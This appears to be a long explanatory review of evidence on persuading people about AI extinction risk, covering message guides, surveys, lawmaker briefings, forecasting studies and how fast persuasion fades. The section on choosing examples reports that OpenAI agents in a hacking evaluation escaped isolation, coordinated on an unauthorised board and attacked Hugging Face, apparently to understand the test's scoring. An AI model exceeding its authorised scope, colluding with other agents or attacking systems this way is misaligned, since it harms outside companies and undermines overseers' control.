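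Soares's main evidence that bluntness works is the praise his book received before publication. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and his co-author approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But few of the famous people they emailed without an introduction replied, and most of the people they asked who work in AI declined to comment. Soares admits that the evidence is partly filtered, and he also uses the post to ask readers to pre-order the book. People who agree to endorse a book are also a poor guide to how a sceptical relative will react.

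Soares's argument about substitution is stronger than his evidence about persuasion. If a speaker who fears extinction talks only about jobs, the listener might come to support grants for retraining but still not know what the speaker thinks about AI. This would count as a success in message tests that measure willingness to act. A campaigner may be content with a new ally, but a friend who later learns what the speaker was really worried about could reasonably feel manipulated.

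It's reasonable to start with jobs if the listener raised the subject or the speaker cares about it too, but it's evasive if the speaker hides their main concern. Friends can talk about several things, unlike a campaigner who may have room for only one message on a poster. A speaker could say, "What worries me most is that people could lose control of AI completely. I know that sounds far-fetched. What worries you about it?" The listener then knows where the conversation might go and can still talk about jobs.

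Soares uses "courage" to mean what people say, not an arrogant tone. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, one reader argued that courageous wording leaves listeners free to disagree, while "we can all agree" decides for them. Another agreed that it helps not to seem ashamed, but thought that treating a belief as obvious is usually a mistake when the audience doesn't see it that way.

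### Fear or hope

The Center for AI Safety's longer guide advises against scaremongering for its own sake, because people given no source of hope will feel hopeless. ControlAI tells speakers to appear calm and to describe the good that carefully developed AI could do. However, the best available experiment suggests that a hopeful message raises perceived risk less than a frightening one.

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles said AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear version covered only the risks, the hope version highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. Afterwards, participants rated the risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high) and answered questions about policy.

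| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Highest after the fear article, then the mixed one, then the hope one |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Higher than in the control group after all three, with no significant difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause on some AI development | Highest after the fear article |
| Intention to read more or start a conversation about the risks | Slightly higher than in the control group after the fear and hope articles |

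The fear article raised the share of people who gave the risk the maximum rating from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who gave the minimum to a third of the control group's. But support for regulation was at least as high among people who read the hope article. Johanna's analysis suggests that this was partly because they found their article more credible and thought regulation more likely to work. Feelings of hope don't seem to have been the reason, since people who felt more fear were also more likely to support regulation.

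The study used only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the articles could have produced these results. Johanna also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study measured only immediate answers and intentions.

Good news about efforts to control AI is different from good news about AI itself. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about AI's effects on the environment with 2,142 Americans. Positive messages made people more optimistic and less supportive of regulation. Mentioning cures for diseases, as ControlAI advises, may have a similar effect. That is no reason to leave out a real benefit, especially if the listener is weighing benefits against risks.

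Anger may do more than fear or hope to get people to act. In the Social Change Lab trial, it was the only emotion that predicted action, according to the LessWrong post. This is a correlation, and people already inclined to act may get angry more easily. Stirring up anger also has dangers. Transformer reports that the Center for AI Safety parted ways with Sherman soon after hiring him, when clips surfaced of him saying the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He later said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want to shut the race down.

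### Expert authority or explanation

ControlAI gives speakers quotations from people who build or study AI, including Sam Altman's description of the bad case as "lights out for all of us" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25% chance of catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. If a listener doubts that the risk is real, ControlAI suggests acknowledging the doubt and then pointing out that the people who know the technology best are worried. The Center for AI Safety also mentions experts, but says nobody in the field has all the answers and encourages speakers to admit their own uncertainty.

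In the July dial tests, chief executives' warnings about AI left conservatives unconvinced. Engagious doesn't explain why, but one reasonable objection is that these executives are still building the technology they warn about. Some listeners may also suspect them of exaggerating its power to impress investors. A speaker can answer the first objection by saying that a person may think a race is dangerous and still believe it is better to be in front. That explains the executives' behaviour, but it doesn't show that they are right about the risk.

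Soares suggests a more combative appeal to authority, which is to ask a dismissive listener what they think they know that Nobel laureates, laboratory heads and the most cited researchers don't. Since experts disagree, the listener could ask him the same question about the experts who think the risk is small. His question also encourages the listener to back down instead of explaining their doubt. It would be more accurate to mention the range of expert estimates as a reason to take the subject seriously, and then explain the step in the argument that the listener questions.

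Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement to slow AI development, compared authority with explanation in a small pilot study. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts. One listed experts' concerns, one argued that AIs could pursue their goals in harmful ways, one explained superintelligence through an analogy, and one told a story about gradually losing control. Afterward, 79% said they had become more concerned, but the differences between the texts' effects were small enough to be due to chance.

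The 79% figure doesn't measure how persuasive the text was, because Wilson had no control group and didn't measure concern before and after. He asked people how the text had changed their concern, which makes the expected answer obvious. Twenty of the participants were also his friends and relatives. The study doesn't show whether authority or explanation works better.

An April 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest. The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, showed 350 Americans one of seven news articles or videos and questioned them before and after. Of those who saw an item from The Economist, 52% became more likely to name AI, or to rank it higher, among the probable causes of human extinction. For two Fox News items, the figure was around 30%. More people trusted The Economist than Fox, which might explain the gap, but the items themselves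 also differed. One of the Fox items, a video, did about as well as The Economist's at raising people's estimates of the probability of extinction.

In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, Grace (2024) describes polls she ran with Nathan Young while they were collecting arguments about AI risk for AI Impacts, a research project. In the main poll, about 500 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven texts, and estimated it again. Afterwards, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average increase was about 1.3%.

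An earlier round, which listed counterarguments with each argument, had the opposite result. 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates still called the argument fairly compelling. Grace calls the polls small and scrappy, and people's answers also depended on whether they used a slider, buttons or a text box. If the pattern is real, presenting counterarguments makes a speaker less persuasive, though it may help the listener reason.

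### Plain words or technical terms

Both organisations tell speakers to avoid jargon. The Center for AI Safety suggests saying "human extinction" or "worst-case outcomes" instead of "existential risk", and "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment". Akshyae Singh, who co-founded a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, told Transformer that he can explain the threats to his parents, and that specialists often make the threats sound more complicated than they are.

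None of these message experiments tested the same argument in both plain and technical language. The closest evidence comes from Wilson's pilot, where the text with the most technical vocabulary, including "convergent instrumental goals" and "utility function", had the lowest average score of the four. But that text also made a different argument from the others, and its lower score could be due to chance. The case for plain language rests mostly on common sense, which is probably enough, since listeners can't assess a claim they don't understand.

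Plain words can still be vague. "Worst-case outcomes" could mean a recession or the end of humanity, so "human extinction" is better if that is what the speaker means. A reader of the New York canvasser's post pointed out that "losing control" is ambiguous too. Ruth's phrase, "an AI that nobody can switch off or correct", is longer but harder to misunderstand.

Sometimes a technical idea is worth explaining without its name. Instead of "convergent instrumental goals", a speaker can say that money helps with almost any plan, and that an AI might gather computing power for the same reason. The listener can question the comparison, perhaps by pointing out that people want money partly because they need to eat. A comparison can also bring in an unrelated argument. ControlAI's comparison of AI with climate change might lead a listener who doubts climate science to doubt AI risk too. Its comparison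 with bridges and aeroplanes, which engineers must show to be safe before people use them, avoids that problem.

### The problem alone or with a remedy

The Center for AI Safety and ControlAI both advise speakers to offer a remedy. The Center for AI Safety mentions government testing, international cooperation and letters to elected representatives. According to its shorter guide, combining reassurance with concrete action makes the topic "feel solvable, not hopeless". ControlAI suggests structuring the conversation around specific policies and pointing to the regulation of food and nuclear technology.

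Johanna's result on regulation supports this advice, since readers who thought regulation would work were more likely to want it. Engagious found that conservatives were more open to specific measures than to "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. The measures included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reports of serious incidents and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Liberals liked the measures too, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government could enforce them.

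Moderate remedies seem to have the widest appeal. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that most respondents preferred measures for deploying AI safely over an outright ban or no rules at all. But a popular remedy isn't necessarily adequate. If a speaker says that AI could kill everyone and then proposes annual reports, the listener may wonder, as Soares thinks politicians did, whether the speaker believes the warning. The speaker can explain that the reports are a first step and say what they would prefer, even if it is less popular.

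Like the Quinnipiac poll, the dial tests suggest that people can agree on a remedy without agreeing about the risk. In the first round, people supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A speaker who wants to know what the listener thinks of the risk has to ask about it separately.

Speakers also shouldn't promise that a remedy will work. Some conservative men in the focus groups worried that American rules wouldn't restrain China, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. A speaker could discuss how such an agreement might work and admit that countries may refuse to sign it or may cheat.

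### Choosing an accurate example

The Center for AI Safety advises speakers to mention real incidents. Its examples include a deepfake that tricks an executive, which is a person misusing AI, and a self-driving car crash, which is a machine failing at its task. Many listeners doubt that an AI would act beyond the limits its developer set, and neither example shows this happening. The Hugging Face attack is a better example, and it is recent enough that people may want to discuss it.

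In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI's agents were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking ability and were supposed to be isolated from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the main purpose was to understand how the evaluation's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

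| Claim | What the attack shows |
|---|---|
| AI agents can act outside their authorised scope | They did, and the target was a real company |
| Developers can fail to isolate agents | OpenAI failed in this evaluation, which doesn't show how often such failures happen |
| Agents can cooperate without permission | Hundreds of them did |
| AIs want to harm people or take power | METR's account of the motive gives no support for this |
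| People can't stop agents that escape | It doesn't show this, since OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them |
| AI is likely to cause human extinction | It supports some steps of the argument, but can't establish the conclusion |

A worried person can point out that the agents didn't need to hate anyone to attack a company. If breaking into a company was a useful step towards understanding a test score, a more capable system might take more damaging steps towards a larger aim. A sceptic can answer that hacking is unsurprising from agents in a hacking test, and that developers will now build better barriers. The attack is consistent with both views. Better evidence would be whether developers get faster at catching such agents, or whether the agents get harder to catch as they improve.

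Summarizing this story as "An AI escaped and tried to destroy a company" misstates the number of agents and their apparent purpose. It also leaves out that the agents were being tested on hacking, and a listener who later learns this may stop trusting the speaker. The early news was incomplete too. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible, and METR's findings came out more than a month after the attack. A speaker should check for a later investigation before relying on the first reports.

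An accurate version can still be short: "In July, AI agents in a hacking test at OpenAI got out and attacked another company, and OpenAI didn't know until that company told it. They were stopped, so it doesn't prove we'll lose control. But it's one reason I don't assume developers will notice in time." The listener can check the facts and disagree with the last sentence.

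## What talks, interviews and briefings about AI risk have changed

It isn't clear that anyone has run a randomised trial of human conversations about AI risk and questioned people again months later. On a few occasions, somebody talked to people about AI risk and then asked what had changed, or counted what they did next, but none of these had a control group. Some listeners have also written about the experience and describe things that the surveys miss.

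### Who moved at the Harvard event

The people who came to the Harvard event in March 2026 had chosen to spend an evening on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of the 89 who answered both surveys, 93% already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% in a 2023 national poll that used the same wording. After the event, 96% of the Harvard respondents agreed, and the share who strongly agreed had risen from 73% to 85%.

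The average estimate of the risk rose by about 6 points, and Kestin and Soares found that most of the increase came from people who hadn't known the subject well.

| How much they had heard about AI risk before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
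| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

These groups started with similar estimates, so the newcomers weren't just catching up. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments that Kestin raised, but only two of the ten experts changed their estimates at all. People who know a subject may simply have already heard the arguments and made up their minds. The order of the questions could also have produced part of the pattern, because the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event, and someone whose view had just changed a lot might conclude that they hadn't known much before.

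The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. But a street epistemologist might ask whether the newcomers' reasons had improved as much as their confidence, since they had spent only about an hour on a question that divides specialists.

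The survey shows that newcomers in a receptive audience will give higher estimates right after a talk, but not how a reluctant relative would respond. Soares gave the talk, Kestin led the conversation that followed, and the published results include nothing after that evening.

### Asking again after five months

The oldest of these cases also has the longest follow-up. In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates talked with 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Though they were specialists in AI, many were new to the arguments about its risks. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, and 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the aims its developers intend.

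Gates presented the researchers with two common arguments, that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers wanted and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were divided on both. Those who disagreed often expected tests or human oversight to catch any problems, or thought designers would avoid giving an AI goals that led to problems.

Five to six months later, Gates emailed follow-up questions to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new at work. The four who didn't reply can't have changed these results much.

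"A lasting effect on your beliefs" could mean many things. A researcher who had become less worried could truthfully say yes, and so could one who had only learned that the field of AI alignment existed. Some may also have said yes out of politeness, because the question came from the interviewer, who had spent most of an hour with each of them. And the researchers had to judge for themselves what had changed their beliefs, which people often get wrong.

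During the interviews, Gates had asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 said they had. These 24 were more likely than the others to report a lasting effect months later. That makes the later answers more believable, since one would expect this pattern if the change was real, though an agreeable person might also say yes both times. The share who said yes in the interviews is inflated, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unmoved.

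Little else predicted who would be affected. Whether a researcher had accepted the two arguments made no clear difference, and neither did when they expected AI to match people across the board. Their stated plans were no better a guide, since none of those who reported doing something new at work had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on AI alignment.

The interviews are now mainly of historical value. Researchers who thought human-level AI would never arrive mostly said they couldn't see it coming from the AI of the time, and that objection is much weaker in 2026. Still, about half of a group of well-informed people thought one conversation had a lasting effect on their thinking, though the size and direction of that effect are unknown.

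### Briefings that end in a signature

A politician who signs a public statement gives stronger evidence of commitment than someone who ticks a box in a survey. ControlAI meets lawmakers one at a time, tells them bluntly that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and asks for their public support. ControlAI (2026) reported in March that it had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices.

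The most detailed figures are for the United Kingdom. By 5 May 2026, 125 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's statement, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the devolved legislatures, and the group had held more than 160 meetings. Among politicians who weren't already supporters when a meeting began, 48.5% went on to sign. These figures appear in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026), and many of them come from ControlAI itself. The assessment recommends more funding for ControlAI and declares a conflict of interest, because its authors belong to a community that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with the group.

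ControlAI wrote to all UK lawmakers, and those who agreed to meet were probably more open to the message than those who didn't. Some might have signed without a meeting. The 48.5% rate therefore doesn't mean that one meeting persuades half of all sceptics. Over 160 meetings, that rate would produce about 78 signatures, which suggests that dozens of the 125 lawmakers who signed did so another way, such as by replying to an email.

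A lawmaker who thinks extinction very unlikely could sign the statement in good conscience. It begins by reporting that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies have called for the risk of extinction to be a global priority, which is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. It then says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and that the government should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The signatures are therefore good evidence that lawmakers support regulation and worry about security, but weaker evidence that they believe the main thing ControlAI tells them.

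Some lawmakers have since gone further. In September the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, that would prohibit superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that by early October more than 70 MPs and peers had urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban. Asking for a ban is a bigger commitment than asking for regulation, so if many of the 70 were among the 93 who had signed at Westminster by May, their support has lasted and grown stronger.

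News events may also have influenced these lawmakers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and in September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, credits Coxon's warning with waking up lawmakers around the world (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*). If he is right, the news helped persuade lawmakers in the autumn. It can't explain the 125 signatures collected by May, before either event.

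Even the 125 early signatures are not independent tests of the same briefing. ControlAI says that support from lawmakers in one major country makes it slightly easier to win over lawmakers in another, so a politician who signs later may be responding partly to the names already on the list. Lawmakers also differ from most listeners because they can act on the problem and supporting causes is part of their job.

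### Eight weeks of argument

An hour can shift some people's views on AI risk. Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, suggest that several weeks don't produce a larger shift in people who have already thought hard about the question.

The first was a tournament in 2022, in which specialists in various threats to humanity spent four months discussing them with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. Both sides had incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that neither side materially changed the other's views. Scott Alexander objected that many of the participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and that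 a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, wasn't long enough to absorb them.

The second project was partly a test of that objection. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, in April and May 2023. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, in which each summarised the other's views. Moderators stepped in when an exchange became combative.

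Before and after, everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose and their mean fell, so they didn't clearly move in either direction. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take the danger seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one of the six cited a better understanding of a relevant fact, which was how often other species died out after humans arrived. Another had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover. The study defined catastrophe as human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting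 a million years, so a takeover that left most people alive didn't count.

The contrast with Harvard is smaller when measured in odds rather than percentage points. The Harvard average rose by 6 points, which multiplies the odds of catastrophe by about 1.3. The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, a fiftieth of a point, which multiplies the odds by 1.2. By this measure, people who started near even odds and people who started near zero responded to a similar degree. This is weak evidence, since a change as small as the sceptics' could easily be noise. Still, percentage points can understate how much a sceptical friend has responded.

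Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap, because participants could summarise the other side's arguments well. They also agreed about much of the future. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful mental work by 2100. They disagreed about how to reason about what would follow. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many steps and started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived.

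The two groups also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. But the sceptics said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory, much as Ruth's uncle Alan asked to see an AI that nobody could stop.

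This is discouraging for a speaker who wants sceptics to adopt their own probability estimate, but there is more reason for hope about finding common ground. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause severe harm over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

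The project had 22 participants and no control group, so its results can't show how much argument moves people in general. The organisers also picked people who disagreed strongly and could defend their views, which excluded those most likely to change their minds. Someone who has never thought about AI risk is in a very different position from a superforecaster who has already written down the reasons for an estimate.

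### How it looks to the listener

Jeffrey Ladish and Eli Tyre, the AI safety researchers and activists in the sceptic's account discussed earlier, had publicly invited people who didn't see how AI could take over to talk with them for 30 to 60 minutes. The sceptic, who wrote *AI Safety*, enjoyed the conversation and thought the format was great. Ladish and Tyre set out specific arguments and seemed mainly interested in which premises sounded plausible to a person who hadn't thought much about them.

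The sceptic remained unconvinced. The case for existential risk seemed to rest on philosophical questions the sceptic had never studied, such as whether a mind could be conscious in a way unlike a human's, so the sceptic gave a lot of weight to the opinion of people who appeared to be experts. An hour-long conversation cannot supply the backing of such people.

A survey taken before and after the call would have recorded no effect, but the sceptic asked for reading recommendations at the end, then compiled a list of sources on both sides and worked through an introduction to the subject by Richard Ngo. The sceptic thought it was useful and even-handed but disputed parts of it. Ngo argues that AIs could surpass people because many of the limits on human brains wouldn't apply to them. The sceptic replied that thinking a hundred times faster would surely help a person, but that nobody knows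 how much. The sceptic came away with better objections and a wish to learn more. Ladish and Tyre could count that as a success if they wanted to help someone reason, but not if they wanted a convert.

A data scientist in Finland found it harder to form an opinion. She had a master's degree in computer science and was building AI systems for a living when she heard about AI risk from friends in her local effective altruism group, part of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Over several years she discussed it with them, read two of the best-known books and took a course. One of the books, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, made her take the risk less seriously. The other, Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, persuaded her that there were sensible ways to approach the problem, though it still seemed remote from any method she used at work. In 2022 she wrote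 that she still had no coherent opinion.

She explained why. When she raised a doubt, friends often sent her a link that seldom addressed it. If she had already read the piece, they might give up and say that people were entitled to different views. She felt that they never treated her concerns as information and were only working out whether she was worth persuading, though she suspected this was partly unfair. When she eventually asked what they had read before they were convinced, they usually said they had started reading because they had always found the subject important.

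She also realised that she had begun to play a part. In discussions she would use the right terms, speak of AI safety as something "we" should work on, and feel relieved afterwards that nobody had noticed. While doing this she lost touch with what she really thought, so the arguments changed the views she was acting out rather than her own. Her friends would have thought she was coming round. If one of them had asked whether the conversations had affected her beliefs, she could easily have said yes out of politeness. This is one person's experience, but it shows how people could report a change of mind in a survey out of politeness, without trying to deceive anyone.

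She wanted somebody to put aside the expert opinions and the probably relevant considerations, and explain clearly what they themselves believed. She thought she might then be able to do the same.

Other speakers report much quicker results. In an online discussion, one person who was worried about AI and claimed no special talent for persuasion described convincing their father within 45 to 60 minutes that AI was a serious problem. The father, a religious man of about 60 with no technical background, ended up concerned that his child wasn't doing more to help. The commenter said that people of many backgrounds regularly reacted in a similar way, and often tried to talk to their own friends about it when given pleasant reminders.

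There is no reason to doubt that the conversation happened as described. The Harvard figures also suggest that newcomers' views shift most, and the father had no working knowledge of AI to test the argument against, whereas the data scientist tested every claim against her job. But the story comes from the person who did the persuading. It doesn't include a count of the conversations that failed to persuade anyone, and people tend to remember their successes. A father may also take a danger seriously for an evening because his child is visibly worried about it. The account doesn't cover what he thought a few months later.

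## How fast a change of mind fades, and why

On other subjects, researchers have followed up with people days or months after someone tried to persuade them and compared them with a control group. The share of the change that remained ranged from almost none to nearly all.

### Ten months after a conversation

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants in their four persuasion experiments to another survey. From the first three experiments, which were about British policy proposals, 2,782 participants rated the same proposals again five to ten months after their conversations, with a median gap of ten months.

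The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, or 5% of the original, and the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or 14%. Both estimates have wide margins of error. The human persuaders' remaining effect could be anywhere from −1.1 to 1.9 points, so between none and about a quarter of the original change may have lasted. For the AI systems, the range is 0.4 to 3.3 points, or 3% to 26% of the original.

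Some of the AI's effect therefore survived, but it may not have faded more slowly than the human effect. The AI systems were still 1.5 points ahead of the human persuaders. If both had kept 14% of their effect, the lead would have been 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error of the measured lead.

In the fourth experiment, on donations to Save the Children, participants got another £1 about four and a half months later and again chose how much to give. By then, neither the AI nor the professional canvassers had a detectable effect on the amount, but the charity still had the money from the first round. Similarly, a friend who writes to a representative on the evening of the conversation can't take the letter back if they later have doubts, which makes it more important not to rush them into writing it.

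Hackenburg and colleagues didn't publish a plan for the follow-up in advance (preregister it), and roughly a third of the participants in the first three experiments didn't return. But people who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as people who had talked to a human, so dropouts probably don't explain the AI's lead.

### Faster and slower fading

The closest comparison is an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which AI systems also argued with British adults about politics (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). When the researchers questioned some participants again a month after conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

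Changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted longer. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had an AI argue with believers for about eight minutes, much as in their later study of facts and warmth. Ten days and two months later, average belief had hardly moved since just after the conversation. The margin of error at two months was about 2.3 points either way, so at most about a seventh of the change had faded. When the researchers assumed that the 14% of participants who didn't return had gone all the way back to their old belief, the effect was 12.7 points, still most of the original.

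Newspaper opinion pieces can also have a lasting effect. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested five of them and found that readers' views on the policies discussed were still different a month later. The effects of deep canvassing on prejudice, described earlier, also lasted for months.

Television advertising had a much shorter effect in a 2006 trial in Texas. Governor Rick Perry's re-election campaign let researchers randomise when its advertisements began in 18 media markets, and interviewers telephoned about 1,000 registered voters a day. The advertisements improved Perry's standing while they aired, but the effect was gone the following week, according to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL.

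| Form of persuasion | Immediate effect | Time until the later survey | Share that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed conversation with a person about British policy | 7.3 points | 5–10 months | 5% (range: none to 26%) |
| Typed conversation with an AI about British policy | 12.9 points | 5–10 months | 14% (range: 3% to 26%) |
| Typed conversation with GPT-4o about British politics | About 10 points | 1 month | 36–42% |
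| Typed conversation with an AI about a conspiracy theory | 16.8 points | 2 months | No measurable loss |
| Newspaper opinion piece | About 0.5 on a 7-point scale | 1 month | Still present |
| Television advertisements for a governor | 4.7 points | 1 week | None detected |

These experiments differed in their topics, participants and questions as well as in how long the researchers waited, so the table's rows can't be read as one group of people followed over time. None was about AI risk.

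### The arithmetic of decay

The two sets of conversations about British politics are similar enough for a rough calculation. If 40% of an effect remains after one month, and 60% of what is left fades each month after that, then 16% remains after two months, 6% after three and about 0.01% after ten. An effect of 12.9 points would shrink to roughly a thousandth of a point. But 14% of the AI systems' effect remained after ten months, and even the bottom of the range, 3%, is about 300 times the predicted amount.

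No constant rate of loss fits both the one-month and ten-month results. If the effect had faded steadily to 14% after ten months, it would have lost about 18% of what remained each month. That would have left 82% after the first month, around twice what the researchers found. The loss seems to be fast at first and slower later, at about 60% in the first month and then an average of 11% of the remainder each month.

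This pattern could arise if a conversation produces two kinds of change, one that fades and one that doesn't. If 14% of the effect were permanent and the rest shrank by 70% every month, about 40% of the original effect would remain after one month, 22% after two, 16% after three and 14% after ten. These numbers only illustrate the idea, and other explanations would fit equally well. The newer AI systems in the ten-month study may also have been better than GPT-4o at producing lasting change, in which case the slowdown comes partly from comparing two different experiments.

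Advertising effects follow a similar curve. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) linked interviews with about 12,000 Americans before the 2000 presidential election to the advertisements broadcast in their areas. Each viewing of an advertisement on the day of the interview had 38 times as much influence as one in the previous six weeks. But an advertisement kept 5% to 10% of its influence after six weeks.

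Hill and colleagues estimated that half of the effect disappears in about four days, but this half-life depends on the assumed shape of the curve. It was 11 days when they assumed that people lost a constant proportion of the effect each day, and 2 days when they assumed a curve that falls steeply and then flattens. A half-life alone therefore gives little idea of how much of the effect will be left after several months.

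A brief change of mind can still matter if someone has to make a decision before it fades. Hill and colleagues found that the short-lived effects of advertising influenced actual votes on Election Day.

### Forgetting and later arguments

A persuasive effect can shrink without anyone changing their mind back, because the control group can catch up. Retention alone doesn't show which group moved. In the worked example near the start, 3 of the 5 points the effect lost came from the control group catching up. This could easily happen with AI risk, because people who never had the conversation still hear the news.

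Other people often play a part when someone changes back, but some possible causes are in the listener's own mind. The simplest is that the listener forgets the reasons. Hill and colleagues describe two ways of forming an opinion. In memory-based judgement, people form a view when asked for one, using whatever they can remember, so a changed view disappears when they forget the reasons for it. In online processing, people update an overall judgement as they listen and then store it, so they can forget every argument and still keep the conclusion.

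Milton Lodge and colleagues showed people the policy positions of fictitious candidates, then later asked them to recall the positions and judge the candidates. The judgements reflected all the positions participants had read, including those they had forgotten, so forgetting the reasons for an opinion doesn't have to undo it.

However, Lodge's participants read everything in one sitting. Mitchell repeated the experiment over several weeks, with one new position each week, and found that the latest position dominated people's judgements. The participants had kept a running verdict but didn't use it. People hear about AI in pieces over months, which is more like Mitchell's version.

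People can remember a message after its effect on their opinions has faded. In the field experiment *"Outside Lobbying" over the Airwaves (2021)*, researchers randomised which interest-group advertisements 31,404 voters received over three weeks. Three of the four advertisements hardly changed opinions, and the effect of the fourth was gone within a day. Voters still recalled the advertisements and remembered a fact from one of them. A person could remember an advertisement but forget why it had seemed convincing.

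Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, who ran the Texas trial, think priming explains their result better than online processing does (*How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, 2011). In priming, a message brings certain thoughts to mind, and people judge by them until other thoughts take over. A listener might rate AI risk highly after an hour's talk about it simply because little else is on their mind.

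Later counterarguments may also cause the fading, which would fit Mitchell's result too. Someone who hears on Monday that AI agents escaped from a test may learn on Thursday that people stopped them. In the Miami canvassing trial, the attack advertisement didn't close the gap between the groups. A counterargument that reaches everyone reduces the persuasive effect only if it works better on people who had the conversation, perhaps because it answers something the speaker told them. This may be especially likely if the speaker left out an obvious objection, since the listener will hear it later from somebody else.

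### Shallow thinking and polite agreement

The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion by the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, predicts that a change of mind is more likely to last if people thought hard about the message. People who find a subject engaging think through the arguments. Others go by surface features, such as how many arguments there are or how credible the speaker seems.

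Chong and Druckman tested this with arguments about urban growth, as Hill and colleagues describe in their review. Most of the change in opinion had disappeared 21 days later, except among the small number of participants who scored highest on "need for cognition", a tendency to think hard about arguments. Researchers can't randomly assign this trait, so these participants may have differed from the others in other ways that affected the result.

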